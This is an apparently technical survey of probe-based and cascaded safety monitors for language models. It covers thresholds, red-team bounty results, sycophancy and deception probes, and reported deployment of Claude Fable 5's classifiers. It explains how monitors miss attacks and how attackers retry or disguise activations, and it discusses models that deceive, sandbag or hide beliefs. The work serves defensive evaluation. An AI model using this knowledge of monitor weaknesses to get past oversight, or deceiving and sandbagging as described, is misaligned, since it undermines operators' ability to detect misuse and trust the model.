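A weaker classifier can also add useful information. McKenzie and colleagues combined their probe with a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model that was worse than the probe at detecting high-stakes conversations. The combination did better than either alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found a similar effect with a cascade that didn't average scores. At some thresholds, it did slightly better than running its large second-stage classifier on everything, apparently because the probe filtered out more of that classifier's false alarms than of its correct flags.

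When the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes, combining them can also reduce costs. On the red-team data, a cascade that escalated by the probe's score and then averaged the two logits stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, at a hundredth of the cost. Since the external classifier accounts for nearly all of the cost, the cascade must have escalated about 1% of exchanges. The production system escalates 5.5%, which makes it about 18 times cheaper than running the external classifier on everything. Its lower threshold costs more but gives more margin for catching attacks that differ from those in the dataset.

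All these results come from fixed sets of examples. An attacker who works against both stages may find prompts that fool both, and the stages' errors would then no longer be independent. Anthropic argues that activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's output. But *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) cites research on attacks that disguise a model's activations to evade probes.

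### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get past the new system with a single method that made the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions. A method worked on a question if the model's answer scored at least half as high for harmful detail as an answer from a model without safeguards.

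The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

If attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the probe system's rate of vulnerabilities would run from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the rate of 0.019 for Anthropic's old pair of classifiers. The evidence that the probe system is more robust than the first cascade is even weaker. Participants found five vulnerabilities in that cascade in 569,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the probe system would have had at most one of the six vulnerabilities found in both combined about half the time.

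The attempts were not independent, since people build on what they learn, and a different group might have done much better or worse. Participants in the first cascade's reward programme also failed to find a method that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme later found such methods, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The newer system also flagged more traffic than the first cascade had refused, 0.050% against 0.036%, so a stricter final threshold could account for some of any gain in robustness. A fairer comparison would set both systems to the same refusal rate on the same traffic. The main reason to replace the first external classifier with a probe is the eightfold saving, because the estimate of that saving does not depend on a handful of successful attacks.

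Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. A cascade adds a handover between stages where such faults can occur, so an operator should test that escalated exchanges reach the second classifier.

### Google's two thresholds on one probe

Kramár and colleagues also paired a probe with a language model, but their probe can block prompts by itself. It passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to Gemini. As in Anthropic's system, any attack below the lower threshold gets through. But some harmless prompts are also blocked, because Gemini never checks those above the upper threshold.

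On live traffic, the upper threshold would save little compute. If it blocked 0.05% of 10 million benign prompts, sending those prompts to Gemini instead would add 5,000 calls to the 800,000 already required by an 8% deferral rate. The threshold's main benefit is that it prevents Gemini from reversing correct blocks by the probe, which was more accurate than Gemini on known jailbreaks.

The simplest way to choose the two thresholds is the band method. Kramár and colleagues start from the single threshold $t$ they would use for the probe alone and defer to Gemini every prompt whose logit lies between $t-δ$ and $t+δ$. At $δ = 0$, the probe classifies every prompt. As $δ$ grows, Gemini classifies more of them and the cost rises.

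The band always extends equally far on both sides of $t$, even if Gemini is much more useful on one side. Their second method therefore searches over all pairs of thresholds. It sorts $N$ validation prompts by probe score and starts by sending all of them to Gemini. It then hands prompts back to the probe from both ends. Letting the probe pass the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts changes the total error by

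$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_i^{\text{pass}} - \ell_i^{\text{Gemini}}\right)$$

where each $\ell$ is the weighted error from that decision on prompt $i$. A similar sum $R(k)$ gives the change from letting the probe block the $k$ highest-scoring prompts. As long as the two groups do not overlap, the choices are independent, and the total change is $L(k_L)+R(k_R)$.

The search repeatedly makes whichever change adds the least error per Gemini call saved. For example, if handing the next 100 prompts at the bottom back to the probe would add one unit of error, and handing back the next 100 at the top would add three, the search raises the lower threshold first. Some changes reduce the error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Gemini gets wrong. A cascade can therefore be cheaper and more accurate than Gemini alone.

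### Why not choose between thresholds at random?

A finite set of validation prompts gives only certain combinations of deferral rate and error. Suppose one pair of thresholds defers 6% of prompts and has an error of 2.0%, while the next defers 10% and has an error of 1.8%. An operator who can defer 8% could flip a coin for each prompt to decide which pair to use. On average, this defers 8% and gives an error of 1.9%.

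Kramár and colleagues use this kind of mixing to draw a continuous curve of cost against error, but they advise against it for stopping misuse. If one pair of thresholds stops an attack and the other lets it through, an attacker can keep sending the same prompt until it gets through. If each pair is chosen at random half the time, ten tries give a 99.9% chance of getting past the monitor at least once. A fixed pair gives the same result every time if the scores and Gemini's answer do not change, so the attacker has to alter the prompt.

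Mixing is also unnecessary for an operator who wants the lowest possible error, because a mixture's error is a weighted average of the two pairs' errors and so cannot be lower than the better pair's. Mixing helps only an operator who wants to use an exact budget that no single pair matches, and the neighbouring pair that falls under that budget would usually be a safer choice.

### How well Google's cascade worked

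With the best thresholds, the cascade deferred about 8% of test prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). Deferring more prompts made the results worse, because Flash replaced some of the probe's correct decisions with wrong ones. Flash also worked better as the second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

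Kramár and colleagues put the cost of a cascade that beats Flash at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of Flash alone. That does not match a deferral rate of 8%, which would make the cascade only about 12 times cheaper if every prompt cost the same. An appendix gives a deferral rate of about 3% at the same setting, which would make it about 33 times cheaper. The one-fiftieth figure may describe a cheaper setting that still beat Flash, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average. An operator planning a budget would still need to measure the deferral rate on its own traffic, because attacks are much more common in Google's test data than on a live service.

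The accuracy result is uncertain too. Most of the settings have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so the cascade's apparent lead over Flash could be due to chance. The researchers also plotted the results of different thresholds directly on the test data. They think this did little harm because they varied only one parameter, but the best point on the curve still looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

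The error bars themselves rest on a rough approximation. For a deferral rate $d$, the researchers treat the cascade's error as

$$(1-d)\times\text{probe error} + d\times\text{Flash error}$$

With $d$ = 8%, the formula gives 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. The formula would be right if the cascade deferred prompts at random, but a cascade is meant to defer the prompts that the probe is most likely to get wrong. The error bars therefore give only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

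Kramár and colleagues do not say whether the probes that Google now runs in Gemini pass uncertain prompts to a second model.

### Deciding which exchanges deserve a second look

Anthropic escalates exchanges with high scores, and Google escalates those with scores between two thresholds. McKenzie and colleagues instead rank a batch of conversations by probe score, send a fixed percentage from the middle of the ranking to a language model, and average its score with the probe's. They use the middle of the ranking rather than scores near 0.5 because their probe's scores are not accurate probabilities.

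This works on their test data because half the conversations are high-stakes, so the boundary between the two groups lies near the middle of the ranking. On a service where one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the middle would be almost entirely benign traffic, so an operator would have to look near the top.

More generally, the operator wants as much accuracy as possible from a limited number of classifier runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues (2025) on how best to combine several monitors under a cost limit.

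Pona and colleagues argue that a probe's uncertainty is the wrong basis for escalation, since the second model may be no better on the cases that the probe finds difficult. They define the value of escalating an exchange as

$$v = P_{\text{expert}}(y) - P_{\text{probe}}(y)$$

where $y$ is the correct label, and each term is the probability that the second model or the probe gives to it. A positive $v$ means that replacing the probe's score with the second model's would help. Because $y$ is unknown on live traffic, they train another probe to predict $v$ from the activations and escalate when the prediction exceeds a threshold.

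In one example, the first probe correctly classified a wrist scan report as low-stakes, with a score of 0.051, but Gemma 3 27B, the second model, wrongly scored it near 1. The uncertainty-based method escalated the report, while the new method did not. In another example, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The first probe was confident but wrong, so the uncertainty-based method did not escalate the request. The new method did, and Gemma's score corrected the mistake.

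To choose the threshold, Pona and colleagues set a limit on the share of exchanges escalated and test candidate thresholds in order, starting with the strictest. They stop at the first threshold for which they can't show with 90% confidence that the share is within the limit. They then choose the most accurate of the thresholds that passed. With a limit of 35%, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than McKenzie and colleagues' method.

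The advantage was larger when the second model was Llama 3.2 1B, which was worse than the probe overall. With that model, the new method escalated only about 35% of exchanges even when it was allowed to escalate 80%, because more calls would have made its decisions worse. A rule that always uses its whole budget would have made those extra calls.

The same procedure can guarantee a level of accuracy while minimizing escalations. In 500 trials with a target of 80% accuracy, thresholds chosen this way missed the target 5.6% of the time, compared with 43.6% for thresholds chosen only to meet the target on the calibration data. However, the safer procedure escalated 45% of exchanges rather than 21%, and in a third of the trials it found no threshold that it could guarantee would meet the target.

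These experiments used balanced test sets and escalated far more than Anthropic's 5.5%, so the gains may not carry over to rare misuse. The limit on escalations would still be useful, because an operator can check it without labels. A guarantee of overall accuracy would not be useful, since a monitor that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate when one exchange in 100,000 is harmful. The operator would need separate guarantees for recall and FPR, and guaranteeing recall would require a large set of labelled attacks.

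## Monitors for sycophancy and deception

The monitors described so far detect misuse by users. Operators can also use probes to monitor the model's own behavior, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or deception. One sycophantic reply rarely does enough harm to justify blocking it, so a sycophancy monitor is mainly useful for measuring how often the model is sycophantic and whether a new version is more so. For that purpose, stable error rates matter more than a well-placed threshold. A single attempt to deceive the operator could be much more serious, but researchers have few trustworthy examples for testing deception probes.

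### How much flattery counts

Sycophancy is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much of it counts. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for neutral answers to people who had described their backgrounds and opinions. They then had it rewrite each answer to be more sycophantic in three steps and less sycophantic in three steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the results from −10 (extreme rejection) to 10 (extreme sycophancy). The supposedly neutral answers averaged 6.0, and at least half scored 8 or more, so a cutoff of 8 would class those as sycophantic. The three more sycophantic levels all averaged between 9.5 and 9.9, so the scores barely distinguished them.

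Probes may work at several cutoffs, so their accuracy may not show which cutoff is right. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looks for sentences in a model's reasoning that influence whether it gives in to the user. Even with a cutoff so low that 45% of sentences counted as influential, a probe on one Llama model had a balanced accuracy above 90%.

Raters also disagree about individual cases. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) used GPT-5 to label conversations, and a human rater agreed with 88% of a sample of 100. If a second rater would dispute 12% of the labels used to measure a monitor's FPR, a result of 1% means little. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) first labelled replies using simple signals, such as whether the model changed its answer to match the user's. When GPT-5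 rechecked the labels, about 25% changed overall, and 46% changed for one type of sycophancy.

Unlike misuse, sycophancy can be common. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports baseline sycophancy in 13 open-weight models ranging from 0.12 to the maximum of 1.00. Blocking every sycophantic reply would make such models unusable. An operator might still intervene in a long conversation if repeated flattery seems to be reinforcing a vulnerable user's delusions. This calls for a threshold on the number of flags in the conversation rather than on a single score.

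Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that researchers can readily measure sycophancy from a model's behaviour. For example, they can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. A probe's advantage is that it can score every reply with little compute on a live service, where nobody has asked the question both ways.

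### Reading sycophancy from activations

Baez and colleagues trained probes on conversations in which a user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion. The assistant corrected the claim or took a neutral position, and the user pushed back. The model being studied then wrote the next reply, either giving in or holding its ground. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the end of the conversation, using 500 examples of each outcome for factual claims and 500 of each for opinions. The table shows AUROC on new examples.

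| Monitored model | Probe trained on | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On Gemma, probes from either kind of training detected both factual and opinion sycophancy fairly well. On Llama, a probe trained only on factual cases did little better than guessing on opinion cases, but training on both kinds fixed this. An operator would probably get worse results on live traffic, because the researchers left out replies that fitted neither label and cut the others down to the most telling part.

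Another method finds a direction in the activations by subtracting averages:

$$v = \bar x_{\text{sycophantic}} - \bar x_{\text{other}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{v\cdot x}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here each $\bar x$ is the average of the activations over one group of replies, and the score measures how far a new reply's activations $x$ lie along the direction $v$. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) used directions of this kind to monitor and change character traits, including sycophancy. A score of zero has no special meaning, so an operator still has to use labelled replies to set a threshold.

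Bohacek and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They kept the features that became steadily more active as answers became more or less sycophantic. A classifier using these features distinguished the most sycophantic, neutral and least sycophantic answers with 98.3% accuracy. A classifier using all the features did equally well on the original data, but its accuracy fell to between 90.0% and 96.7% on three sets of new topics. The classifier using only the selected features was still at least 98.3% accurate on those topics.

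As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only 54% of the time on the original data. The comparison is unfair to Gemini because the answers labelled neutral were the kind it had scored as quite sycophantic. The test also used only the two extremes and the middle of the scale, while many replies in deployment would fall between those points.

A direction that changes sycophancy may not measure it well, so an operator has to test the direction as a detector even if it steers the model well. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that adding directions for general critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built direction on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen. The role directions had little in common with the purpose-built one.

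### From flag rate to true rate

The formula used earlier to estimate a new base rate works much better for a common behaviour than for rare misuse. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. For a flag rate $F$, FPR $f$ and recall $r$, the true rate is

$$\pi = \frac{F-f}{r-f}$$

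Suppose a monitor flags 12% of replies, with an FPR of 5% and a recall of 75%. Then

$$\pi = \frac{0.12-0.05}{0.75-0.05} = 0.10$$

so 10% of replies are sycophantic. Out of 1,000 replies, 100 are sycophantic and the monitor flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the other 900, which makes 120 flags in all. The flag rate is close to the true rate only because the 25 misses partly offset the 45 false flags.

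The estimate is only as good as the error rates behind it. If the operator measured the FPR on $n_0$ labelled benign replies and the recall on $n_1$ sycophantic ones, and ran the monitor on $n$ others, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{r-f}\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}+\frac{\pi^2 r(1-r)}{n_1}}$$

With $n$ = 10,000, $n_0$ = 500 and $n_1$ = 200, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be from 7% to 13%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR, because it applies to 90% of replies. Labelling 5,000 benign replies instead of 500 would cut the standard error to 0.75 points.

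For a single version of a model, reviewers may do better without the monitor. To find 200 sycophantic replies by random sampling, they would have to label about 2,000, and those labels alone would estimate the true rate of sycophancy with a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. The monitor saves work only if the operator can reuse its error rates across many products, languages or versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error rates assumes they do not change, and that the estimate becomes unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate.

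The formula is also unreliable when the behaviour is rare. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, the same monitor flags 5.07% of replies. An operator who had slightly overestimated the FPR at 5.1% would calculate a negative rate of deception. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which applies the method to police crash reports, warns that at a prevalence near one in 1,000 the corrected count is meaningless unless the FPR is almost zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that no correction can recover the true rate when a monitor with low recall flags nothing.

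### Comparing versions of a model

If the monitor's error rates are the same for two versions of a model, the FPR cancels out when the operator subtracts one flag rate from the other:

$$F_2-F_1 = (r-f)(\pi_2-\pi_1)$$

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the same result. The flag rate then moves in the same direction as the true rate at any threshold where recall exceeds the FPR. Suppose sycophancy rises from 10% to 15%. The monitor in the example flags 12% of replies from the old version and 15.5% from the new one. A looser threshold, with 90% recall and an FPR of 20%, would flag 27% and 30.5%. That threshold would be terrible for blocking replies, but the increase is the same 3.5 points.

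A small change in the FPR can produce the same increase without any change in the model's conduct:

| Version | True rate | Recall | FPR | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 75% | 5% | 12% |
| New, more sycophantic | 15% | 75% | 5% | 15.5% |
| New, equally sycophantic | 10% | 75% | 8.9% | 15.5% |

Shifts of this size are plausible, since Shire and Kim found that the false positive rate of probes for harmful prompts at least doubled in 10 of 18 model updates. Averaging the raw scores instead of counting flags would remove the need for a threshold, but a model update could still shift the average.

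The safest remedy is to label a random sample of replies from each version and remeasure the error rates. An operator could also run both versions' replies through a single unchanged model and apply the probe to that model's activations. Updates would then no longer change the model being probed, but a new writing style could still affect the scores, and the probe would have to work on text that another model wrote.

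### A deception probe with a 1% false positive rate

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) sets a threshold for a deception probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains how that probe is trained. The model reads an instruction to pretend to be honest or deceptive, then the beginning of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The text stops before the statement becomes true or false, so the probe has to learn how the instruction affects the activations.

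The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of the reply's tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies from the Alpaca dataset. Their test sets included role-played deception, an AI agent concealing insider trading, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on sets such as insider trading and sandbagging, and its reported recall on the role-playing set was 96%.

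In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. Calibrating on the averages instead raised the threshold and reduced recall to 73.2%. The higher threshold is unexpected, since averages usually vary less than single token scores. It may be due to short replies with high averages, which have less influence when tokens are pooled because long replies contribute more tokens.

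The 1% FPR also applies only to ordinary chat. Natarajan and colleagues note that such probes often flag innocent fiction and role-play, so the FPR would be higher on a service with many such conversations.

### Lies the probe has not seen

Most tests use models that have been instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide information, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the models' written reasoning revealed it. They retrained the probe for each model and set its threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on Alpaca.

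The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest replies it passes) was 0.85 on instructed lies but 0.52 on the trained models. If the FPR stayed at 1%, recall would have fallen from about 71% to about 5%. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe could still rank some lies above honest replies, but the threshold was too high to catch most lies.

A second probe, which read the model's activations as it answered yes or no to whether it had lied, did somewhat better. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

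In 2024, Anthropic reported good results with probes on models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, but left open whether such probes would detect deception that arose naturally.

Choosing a probe for each kind of deception can improve detection. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instruction pair, one honest and one deceptive, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. With the standard pair, the AUROC on one set of lies told under pressure was 0.374, so honest replies tended to score higher than lies. Instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.721 for the best single alternative and 0.797 for the best probe for each dataset, chosen with hindsight.

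Running many specialised probes raises the combined false-positive rate (FPR). Sixteen probes with an FPR of 1% each could together flag as much as 16% of honest replies. To guarantee a combined FPR of at most 1%, the operator would have to limit each probe to about 0.06%, which would lower its recall.

The newest test, from November 2026, showed the same weakness in larger models. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies that four open models had been instructed to tell. The probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds of lies. Training on more instructed lies usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting the other kinds.

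On one dataset, where models give wrong answers to hazardous questions, AUROC fell to 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Mislabelling may explain part of this, because an automated check by Cooney and colleagues disputed 34% of the answer labels on Llama's supposed lies there. But the failure extends beyond bad labels and one group's probes. In a retrospective on a lie-detection contest, EleutherAI reported that all five linear probes it tested ranked examples the wrong way round on at least one unfamiliar dataset, an error that no choice of threshold can fix.

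Hopkins and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained language models to detect lies from text. The detectors had an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie used in training and 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Detectors trained on one kind of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other kinds, but detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognised sandbagging.

Choosing which activation directions a probe uses can recover some of the lost accuracy. Yoo and Skapars had a language model pick the directions that seemed to represent deception in general. Restricting a probe to these directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on false reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

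All these tests depend on knowing which replies are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that this requires knowing what the model believes and intends. A model that plays a dishonest character may only be following instructions, and a prompt can change what the model treats as true. An operator can set a deception threshold by measuring false alarms on ordinary replies, but cannot reliably measure what share of real deception the monitor would catch.

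### Use on real transcripts

Anthropic has used activations to search for deception during training. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled training transcripts. It flagged those in which features for deception, cheating and other concerns exceeded the 99th percentile, then grouped them and filtered for worrying conduct. A percentile threshold supplies a steady number of transcripts to examine. But if the pipeline recalculates the percentile for each batch, it will flag about 1% of transcripts for each feature however often the model deceives, so the flag rate cannot show whether deception is becoming more or less common.

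Anthropic's April 2026 system card also describes a check on 465 transcripts from internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. In seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%), a system that describes activations in words found signs that the model thought it was being tested. A false positive rate of 0.3% could account for all seven. A simpler probe for the same belief was "somewhat noisy" and agreed only weakly with these descriptions.

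As described earlier, OpenAI's monitoring of internal traffic for misalignment includes activation probes. The sycophancy and deception studies above used constructed datasets, and none of them reports a probe's flag rate, FPR or recall on customers' live traffic.

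## What companies have reported from deployment

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all monitor live traffic for dangerous requests. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors interrupt people and what it changed after users complained. Google has released detailed test results but no figures from deployment, and OpenAI has described the structure of its biology monitor.

### The first constitutional classifiers

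Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Paid attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be useful to customers. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

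On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, a 0.38 percentage point increase in the refusal rate means 38,000 extra refusals a day. The system Anthropic later built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which includes a probe, would have flagged about 5,000 and needs far less compute. The operator pays for compute on every exchange, including the vast majority unrelated to weapons, and each new topic the classifiers cover adds false alarms. The compute and false alarms are easiest to justify for a few catastrophic topics. In biology, Anthropic at first used its classifiers only on "a narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries".

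### Google's and OpenAI's monitors

Google has confirmed that probes against cyber misuse run in the public versions of Gemini, but it has not published their thresholds or their flag and false positive rates on user traffic. The error rates that Kramár and colleagues report come from test sets, where the research probe flagged 6.71% of short, legitimate security questions. Users can't tell whether the deployed probe flags legitimate security questions as often.

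OpenAI's biology monitor has two tiers. First, a fast classifier detects whether an exchange concerns biology. If it does, a second model reasons about the content to determine whether it is dangerous. OpenAI has described the first tier as a topic classifier, not as a probe on activations.

The first stage of Anthropic's system for Sonnet 4.5 looks for signs of harm, so it can ignore most benign biology, which a topic classifier would escalate. If 2% of exchanges concern biology and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, even a perfect topic classifier escalates 2,000 exchanges for every harmful one. But a topic classifier forces an attacker to disguise the subject of a request, which is usually harder than disguising its purpose. Using one as the first tier also means that OpenAI has to change only the second tier if it changes its mind about which biology is dangerous.

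### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with much broader blocking than on its earlier models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic for cyber misuse and escalates suspicious traffic to a trained language model. That language model decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's output into account. The launch announcement is less clear about the probe, because it calls the classifiers "separate AI systems", which sounds like external classifiers alone. The cascade follows the design used for Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic published the escalation rate and the probe's weight in the final score. The card's description of the cyber safeguards gives neither figure for Fable 5.

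In August, Anthropic described its biology safeguards only as "smaller, automated AI systems", so it is unclear whether they use a probe.

To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected forbidden exchanges, altered them to imitate the jailbreaks it worried about most, and repeatedly added attacks generated by its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks performed by AI agents because these make large-scale abuse possible. Other classifiers covered biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and the development of frontier language models. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed the last of these safeguards to send flagged requests to an Opus model, as the others already did.

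In early data, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If sessions averaged 20 queries and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of queries, five times the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. If flags cluster within sessions, the share of queries would be higher.

### What fallback does to the figures

The effect of a flag depended on how people reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice naming the model that had replied. Software that called Fable 5 through the Messages API, Anthropic's interface for developers, got a refusal by default and a category for the reason. Its developer had to write a retry or turn on automatic fallback.

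One threshold can't suit both groups. With the invented costs used earlier, fallback is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 90,000, but an operator who can only refuse should do so only above about 1 in 10,000. A threshold chosen for the apps would be too low, by a factor of about nine in probability, for developers who had not switched on fallback.

Refusal rates can also leave out false positives when flagged questions fall back to another model. Anthropic reports that, with the classifiers and model switching active, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of sensitive but acceptable questions through the API without a system prompt and 0.49% on the Claude.ai website. If Opus 4.8 answered a question after a mistaken flag, the test presumably counted that question as answered, so many unwanted fallbacks could have occurred despite the low refusal rates.

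Fallback limits what a flagged attacker can gain. Because the classifiers fired consistently in its cyber tests, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, which they could already use. That conclusion holds only when the classifiers fire, and the tests did not include attempts to evade them.

The stronger model may give some help before a session is flagged. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), but only after an average of 27 turns. Session-level recall counts all 407 as caught, regardless of what the model had done before the flag.

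### The safety margin

Users soon complained about false positives. On June 30, when Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return after its suspension, it said that many of these were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, and it calls these requests the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

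A margin helps because classifiers' scores are noisy. Suppose some requests are just harmful enough to break the rules, and wording and classifier error spread their logits in a bell curve around the policy line, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold on the line would miss half of these requests. Lowering it by 1.64 would cut the misses to 5%, and lowering it by 2.33 would cut them to 1%. But the classifier would then also block the benign requests that score between the new threshold and the line.

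The margin also absorbs weak jailbreaks. If a jailbreak lowers a request's logit $z$ by $δ$, the request gets past threshold $τ$ only when

$$z-\delta \le \tau$$

If the threshold is $τ$ = 0 and a jailbreak lowers logits by $δ$ = 2, a fairly harmless request with a logit of 1 drops to -1 and gets through. A request for a working attack with a logit of 4 drops to 2, so the classifier still blocks it. Anthropic considers the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 a milder jailbreak of this kind because, in its view, the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work. A universal jailbreak would bring a whole class of dangerous requests below the threshold.

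After Fable 5 was available again, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, breaking out of a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
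| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Some very similar requests belong in different categories. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. Finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other widely available models could find it and high-risk otherwise. As other models improve, some high-risk requests become low-risk, and a classifier trained on the old labels will block them unnecessarily.

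The categories also affect what counts as an error. Penetration testing is legitimate because the client has given permission for the attack, but Anthropic intends to block it on Fable 5 and so can treat the block as correct. An FPR calculated from Anthropic's categories would leave out penetration testers and understate how many legitimate users the monitor interrupts.

### New thresholds or new classifiers

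Readers can't tell from a fall in blocks alone whether a company raised the threshold or improved the classifier. Legitimate users would notice the same improvement either way, but a higher threshold would also make the monitor easier for attackers to get past.

Anthropic has been clear about the method for some of its changes but not for others:

| Date in 2026 | Reported effect | Method |
|---|---|---|
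| June 9 | Larger cyber margin, and nearly all biology blocked | Deliberately broad classifiers; the role of the threshold is not stated |
| June 30 | One bypass blocked in over 99% of cases, with more false alarms in coding | Newly trained classifier |
| August 7 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Rewritten rules, new training data and retraining |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch | A changed cyber policy and updated safeguards; no separate effect given for the threshold |
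| November 9 | Fable 5.2 has about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Not stated in the published coverage |

Anthropic retrained the classifier in June in response to the Amazon researchers' bypass, which had led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Lowering the threshold might also have stopped the bypass, but it would have added false alarms on every kind of request. Training on new examples adds false alarms mainly on requests similar to those examples. Looking for vulnerabilities is similar to ordinary debugging, which is probably why the new classifier flagged more routine coding. Anthropic has not said how many more requests the classifier flagged, or how many attempts the 99% figure is based on.

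The fix probably did not prevent much harm. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass would presumably rate at or near the bottom of the severity scale that Anthropic proposed in July. That scale gives its lowest rating, "Informational", to a jailbreak that lets attackers do no more than they could with their existing tools, however easy it is to use. But the export controls gave Anthropic a strong reason to block the bypass.

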